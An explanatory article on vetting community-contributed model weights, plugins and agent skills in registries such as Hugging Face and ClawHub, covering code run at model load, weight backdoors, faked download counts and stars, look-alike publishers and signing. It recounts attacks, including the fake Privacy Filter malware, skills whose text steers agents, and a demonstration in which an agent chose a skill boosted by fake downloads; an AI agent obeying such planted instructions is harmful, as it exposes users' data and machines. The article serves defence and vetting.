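# Vetting community-contributed model weights, plugins and skills in AI registries

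## What AI registries distribute and what vetting must decide

An AI registry is a site that lists or hosts AI components for other people to install, mainly model weights, plugins and skills. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, stored in one or more large files. A plugin is software that connects a model or agent to outside tools or data. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. People increasingly let AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions such as running commands or sending messages, choose which components to install. Almost anyone can publish a component, and a person who installs one often lets a stranger's work run on their computer. Vetting means deciding which components deserve that trust.

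The volume of material limits how anyone can vet it. Hugging Face, the best-known model registry, hosted around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. By September it had more than 3 million, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. That is an increase of well over 3,000 models a day, far more than any staff could examine by hand. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the deal had not closed by 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that day that Nvidia aimed to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory clearance.

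Skill registries are much younger and have grown faster. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine. It listed 18,412 skills on 9 March 2026, and *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,755 skills from it that month. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) counted 67,478 on 31 May, about 3.7 times the number listed twelve weeks earlier. Two other skill registries, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, listed 86,800 and 36,109 skills on 9 March, with a good deal of overlap between them.

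### From upload to use

To share a model on Hugging Face, its maker creates a repository (a folder with a recorded history) and uploads the weights, a configuration file and usually a model card, a page that describes the model and its limitations. A user then calls a loading function in a library such as transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. The library downloads the files, builds the network that the configuration file describes and loads the weights into it.

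Code from the repository can run during this loading step, before the model generates any text. Some weight files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program opens the file. Other repositories include separate Python files, because a new model design may have parts that a configuration file cannot express. The user allows these files to run by enabling a setting called trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate this common practice with DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese model, and they analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five platforms. Such code has the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts, so it can read the user's files, record keystrokes or open a connection that lets an outsider control the machine.

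Weights can also do harm later, when the model is in use. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and it requires no code in the file. The harm comes through the model's output, so its extent depends on what the application acting on that output is permitted to do. A bad answer in a chat window does harm only if a person believes it, while an agent with access to a mailbox may act on it directly.

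A plugin is usually a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer publishes the server, and a user connects an agent to it by adding an entry to the agent's settings. The MCP Registry's *Adding a new package registry* distinguishes local servers, which the user's software downloads and runs, from remote servers, which it reaches at a web address. The risk from a local server begins at installation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server* warns that when an agent program offers one-click installation, a malicious configuration spread through a link can run arbitrary commands on the user's system. The proposal would require such programs to show the full command and get the user's consent before running it.

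A remote server runs nothing on the user's machine, but its operator receives whatever data the agent sends. Local and remote servers both supply a plain-language description of each tool, and Koc and colleagues point out that an agent may treat that description as an instruction. A plugin can therefore do harm through an agent's permissions as well as its own.

Some plugins bundle several of these. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, a plugin for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can include skills, further agents, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). Users first add a marketplace, which is a catalogue of plugins, and then choose plugins from it. Whoever compiled the catalogue may not have made the plugins. Claude Code's documentation warns that both plugins and marketplaces can execute arbitrary code with the user's privileges, as *Claude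 Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* reports.

A skill's author uploads a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description. When an agent starts up, it places the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request. If the agent judges a skill relevant to the task, it reads the whole SKILL.md file into its context, the text the model works from, as Anthropic describes. From then on, the skill's author is in effect giving the agent directions, which it can follow using every permission it has, such as permission to read files, run commands, call outside services or send messages. Because the description is already in the prompt, it can have some influence even in a session that never calls for the skill.

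Many skills contain no program code. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. The ClawHub figure is uncertain because Koc and colleagues found code files in only 10.06% of their ClawHub records from late May. However, they counted the cleaned files they had prepared for release, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. By either count, a code-only check would find nothing to inspect in more than half of all skills.

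### Registries that host and registries that point elsewhere

Hugging Face and ClawHub host the files they list. A user who installs a component downloads it from the registry's own storage, so the operator can scan the exact files users will get, keep old versions and stop distribution.

Other registries hold only an index. Skills.sh, operated by the web company Vercel, lists public skills and ranks them by number of installations. Its command-line tool installs the files from their authors' GitHub repositories. Authors do not have to register. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, a skill is listed once somebody installs it with usage reporting switched on. SkillsDirectory also points to GitHub, and its command-line tool fetches skills from there, but its website offers downloads too. Its operators moderate submissions and, like ClawHub's, require publishers to log in with a GitHub account.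 The MCP Registry, an index of MCP servers, stores descriptions and pointers, while the software sits in general package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). It leaves security scanning to those package registries and to the marketplaces that build on its data.

An index costs little to run and can list many items, but its operator has little control over what users receive. For example, partner companies audit the skills on Skills.sh, but each result applies only to the files as they were when audited. A user who installs the skill a week later gets whatever the author's repository contains by then. If a skill has a problem, Skills.sh's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs users to open an issue in the author's own repository, which is of little use if the author can't be trusted.

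Pointers also break. Holzbauer and colleagues gathered about 112,600 entries from Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory and found that 21,800 listed skills were no longer in the repositories the indexes named. Another 188 repositories had become private or required a login. A link that leads to a new owner is worse than a dead link, and this can happen when an outsider registers an account name that its previous holder has given up.

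### Hashes, commits and namespaces

A hash is a short string computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one byte changes the hash, so a user who knows the correct hash can recompute it after a download to check that the file is the right one. Some software does this automatically. For example, when ClawHub has a plugin's packaged file, OpenClaw checks the download against the hash that the registry supplies. A match shows that the file arrived unaltered, but not who wrote it or whether it is safe.

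A commit is a saved state of a whole repository in Git, the version-control system behind both GitHub and Hugging Face, and is identified by a hash. Pinning means requesting one exact version of a component by its content hash or commit instead of by name. On Hugging Face, the user does this by supplying the full-length commit hash, since the common seven-character abbreviation does not work, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*. A user who doesn't specify a version gets the latest files on the repository's main branch, so the same code can load different files on different days.

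A version label such as "v1.0" does not pin a download to fixed files, because an attacker who gains control of a repository can replace the files and attach the old label to the replacements. For this reason Bandit's *B615*, a rule in a program that searches Python code for security mistakes, flags downloads that name a label or a branch as well as downloads that name no version. On ClawHub, by contrast, each release creates a record that nobody can alter afterwards, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, although the label "latest" still moves from one release to the next. A user who stays pinned to one version, however, misses any later fixes.

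The namespace is the part of a component's name that identifies its owner, such as deepseek-ai in deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1. A registry lets only the account or organisation that holds a namespace publish under it. This prevents a stranger from uploading to deepseek-ai, but not from opening an account with a similar name. Anyone can also duplicate a public model on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, the copy keeps the original's name under the new owner's namespace, but its history is reduced to a single commit, so the copy has no record of earlier changes. The MCP Registry ties names more closely to identities outside the registry. A publisher can use a name beginning with com.example only after proving control of the matching web domain, and a similar rule applies to GitHub accounts.

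### Four questions for vetting

Anyone who vets a component, whether a registry's staff or a single user, has four things to find out:

1. Is this the publisher it claims to be?
2. Does the file run hidden code?
3. Does the component behave as described?
4. Will it still do so after the next update or change of owner?

A reassuring answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, adds malicious loading code and offers the result as an improved version. Checking the publisher's identity helps against this attack because the copy comes from a different account. They also describe an attacker who takes over a trusted maintainer's account and uploads the same code to the original repository. The genuine account and high download count then encourage users to enable trust_remote_code.

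Skills from honest publishers can also behave in ways that raise concerns. One skill that Koc and colleagues discuss controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It does what it promises, but it also accepts commands through the Telegram messaging service and other channels that its description does not properly disclose and that lack clear access control. ClawHub's automated review rated the skill suspicious, which seems right even though nobody suspects the author of malice.

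A registry may also refuse a component for reasons outside the four questions. ClawHub gave a "malicious" verdict to a browser-automation skill that advertised getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Its description was accurate, and the person installing the skill was not necessarily the one at risk, so refusing to distribute it was a judgement about acceptable use.

The table matches the main vetting mechanisms to the questions they address. A component is orphaned if its maintainer has left or its owner's account is gone.

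| Mechanism | Question it addresses |
|---|---|
| Verified namespaces, signatures and records of origin | Is this the publisher it claims to be? |
| Scanning of model files; storage formats that cannot run code | Does the file run hidden code? |
| Automated scanning of skills and plugins | Does it run hidden code, and (in part) does it behave as described? |
| Human review | Does it behave as described, in the version reviewed? |
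| Pinning; rules for orphaned components | Will it still do so later? |
| Download counts, likes and stars | None directly; other people's use is an indirect hint about behaviour |
| Removal | None in advance; it limits the harm after a wrong answer |

Every vetting mechanism makes two kinds of error. It produces a false positive when a scanner or reviewer flags a harmless component, and a false negative when a harmful component passes. A stricter scanner generally produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, which drive users away from honest publishers and lead people to ignore warnings.

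Whether a flag is a false positive depends on what the flag means. Koc and colleagues mention a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's own login token. One scanner gave it a risk score of 100, while the registry's overall verdict was clean. The score was reasonable as a warning about what the skill can access, but it would have been a false positive if it was meant as an accusation of malice.

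False positives can also outnumber real detections when harmful components are rare. Of the 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues analysed, the registry's automated review classified 206, or 0.3%, as malicious. Nobody has confirmed those classifications individually, but if they are about right, a scanner that caught all 206 and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless skills would raise about 670 false alarms, more than three for every malicious skill it caught.

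## Download counts, likes and stars as evidence of trust

Registries display popularity figures beside nearly every component, and many users read them as a recommendation. Hugging Face shows downloads and likes, ClawHub shows downloads, and Skills.sh shows installations. GitHub, which stores the skills that Skills.sh lists, shows stars. Account holders star a repository to bookmark it or express approval. None of these figures comes from inspecting the component. Their value as evidence depends on what the registry counts and how hard the count is to inflate.

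### What the counters count

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts a download each time someone requests one of a model's "query files", which by default are config.json and a few others like it. It doesn't count every file because a large model may have dozens, which would exaggerate its use. A HEAD request also counts, although it retrieves only details such as a file's size, so the number can rise without anybody receiving the model's weights. The site does count every file in GGUF, a format for running models locally that holds weights, metadata and a chat template. A person who copies a repository containing ten GGUF files therefore adds ten downloads.

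Hugging Face does not check whether download requests come from different people. Its *Publisher Analytics* page describes the figures as "not deduplicated by user", so an automated test system that requests a model a thousand times adds a thousand downloads. The rule for datasets is stricter, because everything that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes counts once, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. Publishers on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy logs that let them count distinct users, but only for their own repositories, so someone deciding whether to trust a stranger's model sees only the raw total.

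Honest developers sometimes send requests only to increase a download count. Software Mansion's *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()* documents a function that increments the counter when an app fetches a file from one of the company's own repositories. This shows how little a "download" involves.

The totals are also approximate. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that the all-time counts of three popular models had fallen by 3.6% to 10.4% between 8 and 13 June, although an all-time count should never fall. A staff member replied that this was a known issue and the team was working on it, but did not give the cause.

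Hugging Face also has a trending list, but its formula is unclear. When a forum user asked in *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?* whether downloads, likes or updates matter, the only reply was that the criteria were probably not public. Recent activity must weigh heavily, because a repository less than a day old has reached first place.

ClawHub ranks skills with more downloads higher in its search results. For *Hijacking trust* (2026), the security company Silverfort examined the registry's code and found two checks on the download count. ClawHub limits how many requests one user or internet address can make, and it counts at most one download of a skill per hour from the same user or address. Skills.sh relies on the usage reports that Holzbauer and colleagues describe, so it misses installations by people who have switched reporting off.

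If a registry counts anonymous downloads, the count is easy to inflate because each request adds one and a program can send thousands in minutes. Limits per internet address make this harder, since an attacker then needs more addresses or more time. Likes and stars are harder still to inflate because each one needs an account, but where registration is free, an attacker can create accounts in bulk or pay somebody who already has them.

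### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model with public weights that finds and removes personal information in text. An imitation named Open-OSS/privacy-filter soon appeared on Hugging Face (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it on 7 May, described it in full in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The model card repeated OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's own document about the model. The only difference was an instruction to copy the repository and run a script.

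The script began with dummy code that looked like a model loading. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight. Because the command was stored outside the repository, the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository. On Windows, this led to a program that collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Discord credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. On macOS and Linux, the step failed silently. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the whole machine as compromised and replace every password stored on it.

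Before Hugging Face disabled access, the repository had reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its best evidence is the names of the accounts that liked the repository. Of the 667 names, 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. Many real people choose names like these, but a program probably created the accounts, because 98.5% of them used one of these two exact formats.

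The evidence about the downloads is less direct because the public total doesn't show who made the requests. Nobody outside Hugging Face can tell from it how many people downloaded the files, or how many of them ran the script.

Some of the suspect accounts also followed a user called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories in that user's account with a nearly identical script and names borrowed from well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. They dated from 24 April, so they had been available for almost two weeks without appearing on a trending list.

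### Demonstrations on ClawHub

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of the security company Dvuln, showed how easily someone could manipulate a skill registry's rankings. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" on ClawHub, then named ClawdHub, that promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, anyone who used it saw a message saying they had been hacked, but the hack was harmless.

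O'Reilly then used a script to push the skill's download count above 4,000. He told the technology news site The Stack that the registry did not limit request rates or check for repeated downloads by the same person. The skill rose to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment. "Users see a high download count and assume popularity equals safety," O'Reilly said, adding that the site's design encouraged people to sort by popularity.

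Peter Steinberger, who created the agent that the registry serves, told critics that the agent was a free hobby project, unfinished and less than three months old, and that most non-technical people should not install it. O'Reilly told 404 Media that Steinberger took the reports seriously and quickly began making fixes.

By March ClawHub had the request limit and the hourly rule, but Silverfort found that neither protected the download count, because another function in the registry's code could also raise it. The developers had apparently meant this function for internal use, but anyone could call it, without any checks. Silverfort published a skill that connected an agent to Outlook and also sent the user's name and domain to Silverfort's server. Silverfort then used the function to add more than 20,000 fake downloads, and within minutes the skill was first in its category. Over six days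 it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Some people may have run it many times, so the number of people affected may be lower. OpenClaw's team fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort's report.

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for managing email and calendars. ClawHub's search scores each result by how well the skill's text matches the request and how many downloads it has. The agent picked Silverfort's skill and explained that it had the highest score. A single trial by a company that sells security software can't establish how often agents would do this. But a more cautious model would have had the same problem, because the score it received already included the fake downloads.

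Malicious skills from real attackers have also had high download counts. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* (2026) describes one, named "clawhub", that had 7,743 downloads when a researcher identified it on 2 February. It disappeared from the registry the next day, and the attacker returned with a renamed version that same day. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports on omnicogg, a skill that posed as a tool for connecting to many services and passed 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks. In both cases, the count alone can't show how many downloads came from victims and how many were faked to inflate it.

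### Purchased stars

Merchants sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. The first is a throwaway account that stars a single repository and does almost nothing else. The second is a set of accounts that act together, identified as a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which every repository received stars from 25 or more of the accounts within 30 days. Merchants tend to produce one pattern or the other because they have a limited stock of accounts and promise delivery by a set date.

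The search yielded six million suspected fake stars. Innocent users can fit either pattern, however, and fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore concluded that a repository had run a campaign only if it met two conditions:

- In at least one month it gained more than 50 suspected stars, and these made up over half of that month's total.
- Suspected stars made up more than 10% of all the stars it had ever received.

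This left 18,617 repositories. About 90% of them had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This suggests that most of the detections were right. The method also found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that others had already documented.

Fake-star campaigns surged in 2024. In July, 16.66% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had run one. In a sample of repositories with campaigns that were still online, AI projects were the largest category after spam and phishing.

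Bought stars are a poor investment for an honest start-up. Hao He and colleagues found that they attracted attention for less than two months and then became a liability. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns were found on GitHub's trending page, although the researchers' archive of that page covered just five programming languages and so missed some. A short-lived boost may still be enough for a malware author, because about 84% of the repositories were active for under ten days and the boost could last as long as the attack.

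### Whether popular skills have fewer problems

If popularity were a good filter, one might expect scanners to flag popular skills less often. Holzbauer and colleagues compared scan results for skills on Skills.sh, counting a skill as flagged if at least one of the registry's scanners flagged it.

| Skills on Skills.sh | Number scanned | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62,219 | 19.29% |
| In repositories with over 1,000 stars | 7,725 | 21.44% |
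| With over 1,000 installations | 755 | 16.16% |

The differences are small and point in opposite directions. Stars are an especially imprecise guide because they are given to a whole repository, so a skill added last week to a famous project appears beside all the stars the project earned for other work.

A study by the security company Snyk seems to contradict this. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh and all 3,984 in a copy of ClawHub from early February. They reserved the label "critical" for signs of an actual attack. Their scanners reported hidden or deceptive instructions in 2.6% of the ClawHub skills, malicious code in 5.3% and suspicious downloads in 10.9%, but none of these in the Skills.sh top 100.

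A skill can be flagged without being malicious, and popular skills often have good reasons to handle passwords or fetch web pages. Even among the Skills.sh top 100, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 9% fetched untrusted outside content and 5% handled credentials insecurely. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 flagged skills alongside the projects they came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

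Malicious skills are so rare that they barely affect the overall flag rate. Suppose scanners flag 19% of harmless skills and every malicious one, and that 0.5% of a group is malicious. Removing all the malicious skills would lower the group's flag rate by less than half a percentage point. Popular skills could therefore be much safer than the rest without a visible difference in the table above.

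Snyk's comparison has weaknesses as evidence that popular skills are safer. It compares the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh with every skill on ClawHub, so the difference may come from the registries rather than popularity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not scan the rest of Skills.sh and caution that this makes a direct comparison difficult. The sample is also small enough that, if hidden instructions were as common in the top 100 as on ClawHub, there would still be about a 7% chance of finding none. Luck is a far less plausible explanation for the absence of suspicious downloads.

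The developer blog Rotifer reported that 17 of the 50 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub (34%) carried a "Suspicious" flag based on OpenClaw's analysis. Holzbauer and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scanner flagged 41.93% of the ClawHub skills it had checked. Because the popular group has only 50 skills, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

### How bought popularity changes the odds

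Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a high count should reassure a user:

P(malicious | popular) = P(popular | malicious) × P(malicious) ÷ P(popular)

A hypothetical registry has 200,000 components, of which 600 (0.3%) are malicious. Of the 199,400 harmless components, 9,970 (5%) are popular.

Suppose first that attackers cannot buy popularity and that 0.5% of malicious components, or 3, become popular anyway. A user who picks a popular component at random then has a 3 in 9,973 (0.03%) chance of getting a malicious one. This is a tenth of the 0.3% risk of picking from the whole registry, so popularity is useful evidence.

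Now suppose that attackers can buy popularity and that 50% of malicious components become popular. Then 300 of the 10,270 popular components are malicious, so the risk of choosing a malicious one from this group rises to 2.9%, almost ten times the risk of choosing at random from all components. Unpopular components are now safer, with a risk of about 0.16%.

Popularity stops being evidence that a component is safe once malicious components are popular as often as harmless ones, here 5% of the time. A registry whose components are almost all harmless can therefore still have a misleading popularity ranking if its few attackers are much more willing than other publishers to pay for a high position.

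### The case for popularity, and ways to make it harder to fake

Long use by many real people is still a good reason to prefer a component. They run it on different machines and for different purposes, and any of them may notice something odd and complain. He et al. show a malware repository with 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes, where a presumed victim had posted a public warning. Time matters too. Users have had a year to object to a component that has been popular that long, whereas the fake Privacy Filter reached first place in less than a day.

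Download counts, likes and stars are weaker evidence of trust when users are unlikely to notice harm. Users have little reason to complain about a program that steals their passwords without their knowledge, and a backdoor in model weights may never activate in ordinary use.

Registries could make their figures more informative by counting distinct users with established accounts. Hugging Face already collects much of the data this would require, since the logs it sells to publishers contain anonymised identifiers for users and IP addresses. But many genuine downloads come from automated systems that do not log in, and an entire university may share one address. A registry could still include these downloads by showing the raw total beside the stricter count.

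A public chart of daily downloads would also help users tell steady growth from an overnight jump. Hugging Face offers publishers on its paid team plans such charts for their own repositories. Requiring components to reach a minimum age before they can appear on the trending list would have kept the fake Privacy Filter off it during those 18 hours, although an attacker could upload a component early and wait.

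The number of other projects that depend on a component is harder to fake than a star count, because an attacker would have to create those projects or persuade other developers to use the component. Hao He and colleagues traced 738 published packages to repositories with fake-star campaigns and found that about 70% had no other package depending on them. This measure suits software libraries better than skills, which people mostly install directly. A new component from an honest publisher will also have no dependents.

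A registry could leave download counts out of the search score for skills that agents choose, so that a fake count could not influence which skill an agent picks. O'Reilly advises human users to look past popularity and check when a component was last updated, what files it includes and who maintains it. Checking the maintainer alone would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, because OpenAI publishes the real one under its own namespace, as openai/privacy-filter.

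## Publisher identity, signatures and provenance records

A publisher's name can be better evidence than a download count, but it is only as reliable as the registry's check on who uses it. Most registries check little more than whether the publisher controls an account.

### Tying a name to a publisher

ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require a GitHub login, which ties each skill to an account but not to a known person. Accounts are free, and the trade in fake stars shows how easily people obtain accounts in bulk. For plugins, ClawHub also requires the first part of the name to match the owner, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. A company whose name is already taken can file a public claim with proof for staff to review.

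On Hugging Face, organisation names go to whoever registers them first. In *Organization Verification*, a forum thread started by abdusahmbzuai, another user complained that outsiders had registered their organisation and were using its logo. A staff member replied that anyone can create an organisation under any name. The site's "Verified" badge, which staff award after a manual check, distinguishes the real organisation.

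The MCP Registry automatically checks that a publisher controls its domain. The publisher creates a key pair and puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file at a fixed address on its website. The login tool then signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. Model Context Protocol advises publishers to delete old keys from their DNS records. The registry tries every valid key it finds there, so a leaked key would keep working until somebody removed it.

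The MCP Registry allows only the owners of a GitHub organisation to publish under names based on it. Previously, any member could do so and could overwrite the organisation's servers. Model Context Protocol states that a publisher must prove control of the name but not of a remote server's web address. The name therefore identifies who wrote the entry, but the agent's data may go to somebody else.

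Skills.sh lists skills based on installation reports and has no publisher login, so a publisher's only identity there is the GitHub account that holds the files. When owners rename accounts or move skills, the site's software merges the installation counts, according to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. The site therefore relies on software to determine whether two names belong to the same publisher.

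Registries also need to keep outsiders from publishing through a genuine publisher's account. Hugging Face offers two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. But programs usually upload with an access token, a long string that works without the second factor. A thief who finds a token in a project's settings can publish as the token's owner.

Trusted publishing lets an automated workflow publish without a stored token. The publisher tells the registry which repository and which workflow may publish. When the workflow runs, the build service, such as GitHub Actions, issues a signed statement that identifies both. If the statement matches the publisher's settings, the registry issues a temporary token. Hugging Face added the method in June 2026, according to *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Its tokens expire after an hour and can cover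 a single repository, according to the release notes for *huggingface-hub 1.19.0*.

ClawHub offers trusted publishing for plugins, but not yet for every release. A plugin's first version needs an ordinary login or token, and so do releases that start automatically when a developer tags a new version. OpenClaw therefore tells projects that use tag-triggered releases to store a token, which leaves them with the risk that trusted publishing was meant to remove.

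### Look-alike names

None of these checks stops an impostor from choosing an unused name that resembles a real publisher's. The fake Privacy Filter came from an account named Open-OSS, which the uploader owned. The name resembles both OpenAI and gpt-oss, the name of OpenAI's earlier open-weight models.

A registry could compare new names with well-known ones. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a detector for skills that would look for names that differ from a known name by only a few letters, swap in letters that are nearby on a keyboard, or sound similar. This should catch simple misspellings. But turning "open-oss" into "openai" takes four single-character changes, and a detector loose enough to flag that would also flag many legitimate short names.

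Registries can at least stop publishers from giving themselves official-sounding labels. ClawHub rejects "verified", "official", "trusted" and similar words as topics, including variants with different capitals or spacing. But it allows different publishers to distribute plugins with the same internal identifier, so users need to check the full name, including the owner.

Looking for the original maker's account is good advice for a new model from a large company, but many people have a legitimate reason to download from someone else. They run quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Third parties usually make these copies (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*), so a user can't find the best one by looking for the original maker's account.

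### How a model signature works

A signature links particular files to a publisher, so users can check them wherever they downloaded them. The main standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which works with Sigstore, a free system for signing software. With Sigstore, the process has five steps:

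1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result in a separate signature file.
4. It records the signature in a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can quietly delete.
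5. After downloading the model, the user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks that the signature came from the expected publisher.

The manifest M pairs the path pᵢ of each file fᵢ with the file's hash H(fᵢ), and the signature is σ = Sign(private key, M). A download passes if Verify(public key, M, σ) succeeds and every file matches its hash in M. One short signature can therefore cover a model of any size, and a changed tokenizer fails the check just as changed weights do. Covering the tokenizer matters because altering a tokenizer file alone can hijack a model's output, according to a May 2026 Dark Reading item listed by the aggregator Toolradar.

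Sigstore lets publishers sign files without having to protect a private key for years, which most people do badly. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to that identity, and the signing program discards the key after use. An entry in Sigstore's public log shows that the signature was made in those few minutes. Publishers who check the log can also find signatures under their identity that they did not make.

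OMS also accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys, and signatures made with these don't have to appear in any public log. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate in any name, so it can show only that the same key signed two releases. Even with Sigstore, the user has to give the verification command the expected identity and its provider, and a user who doesn't know the right values gains little from running it.

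Users also need to get the public certificate from a trustworthy source. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users of NGC, the company's model catalogue, to download the certificate from the same service as the models. An intruder who controlled the service could give new users a false certificate along with false files. Users who had already saved the real certificate would notice the mismatch.

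Who signed the files also matters. The same article illustrates NGC's "Signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. Users check NGC's signatures with NVIDIA's certificate, so the badge confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but it is not direct evidence that they match Meta's original.

For skills, users should also check whether verification covers files added later. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says that strict verification should fail if someone has added unsigned files to the folder. Yet the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement of its signed skills include an option to ignore unsigned files. A user who copies these commands will detect changes to the original files but not added files, which an agent may also read or run.

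### Attestations, bills of materials and cards

Other records describe how a component came about and what it is for. Each depends on the honesty and knowledge of whoever wrote it.

| Record | Usual author | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Holder of the key or account | The signer approved exactly these files |
| Build attestation | Build service | A particular process made the files from particular inputs |
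| AI bill of materials | Publisher | The component uses the listed models, datasets and software |
| Model card | Publisher | The model has the stated uses, training and limitations |
| Skill card | Publisher or registry | The skill has the stated purpose, owner, dependencies and risks |

The best-known scheme for build attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its first build level requires only that a record of the build exist. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, so that the developer can't simply write a favourable one. The third also requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with each other and to keep the signing keys away from the developer's build steps.

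SLSA fits software better than model training. A build service can compile a plugin in minutes, but a large model may take weeks to train on a company's private machines, so the attestation is the company's account of its own work. Attestations are more practical for short steps such as converting or compressing a finished model, but Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined required a record of the calibration data, which guides the compression and affects the resulting weights.

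An AI bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company with complete lists can find every model trained on it. The list is no help if the publisher left the dataset out, and outsiders can seldom tell from the weights alone what is missing.

A record also has to stay attached to the right files. In a GitHub issue, the developer ralphbean notes that signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials can all use the in-toto format for signed statements, and asks whether a model's signature should include the hashes of the other records. Without such a link, someone could pair a properly signed model with an outdated or false bill of materials, and the signature would still pass.

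Model cards are easier to read but harder to check, and they often omit technical details that a later investigator would need. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that only 19 cards named the version of the software that made the compressed files. Almost all of those 19 came from two publishers who use a standard template.

Who writes a skill card depends on the registry. ClawHub's automated review generates the card, according to Koc and colleagues. In NVIDIA's process, the skill's owners are responsible for the card, although software can fill in all the required fields for a person to check. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* treats the card as one part of the evidence and asks reviewers to confirm separately that the description matches what the skill's files do.

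### How much is signed

Signing remains rare outside a few companies. Hugging Face has long let users sign commits, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had any. That count is more than three years old and predates OMS, and the site now has almost fifty times as many models. No comparable count seems to exist for 2026, so it is unclear whether the share has risen.

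NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on NGC since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and datasets, has also tested signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's Kaggle identity, so authors have nothing extra to do.

Signing is further behind for skills. Koc and colleagues describe signing on ClawHub as "proposed, not yet implemented" at the end of May 2026. NVIDIA signs the skills in its catalogue but still calls this an experiment.

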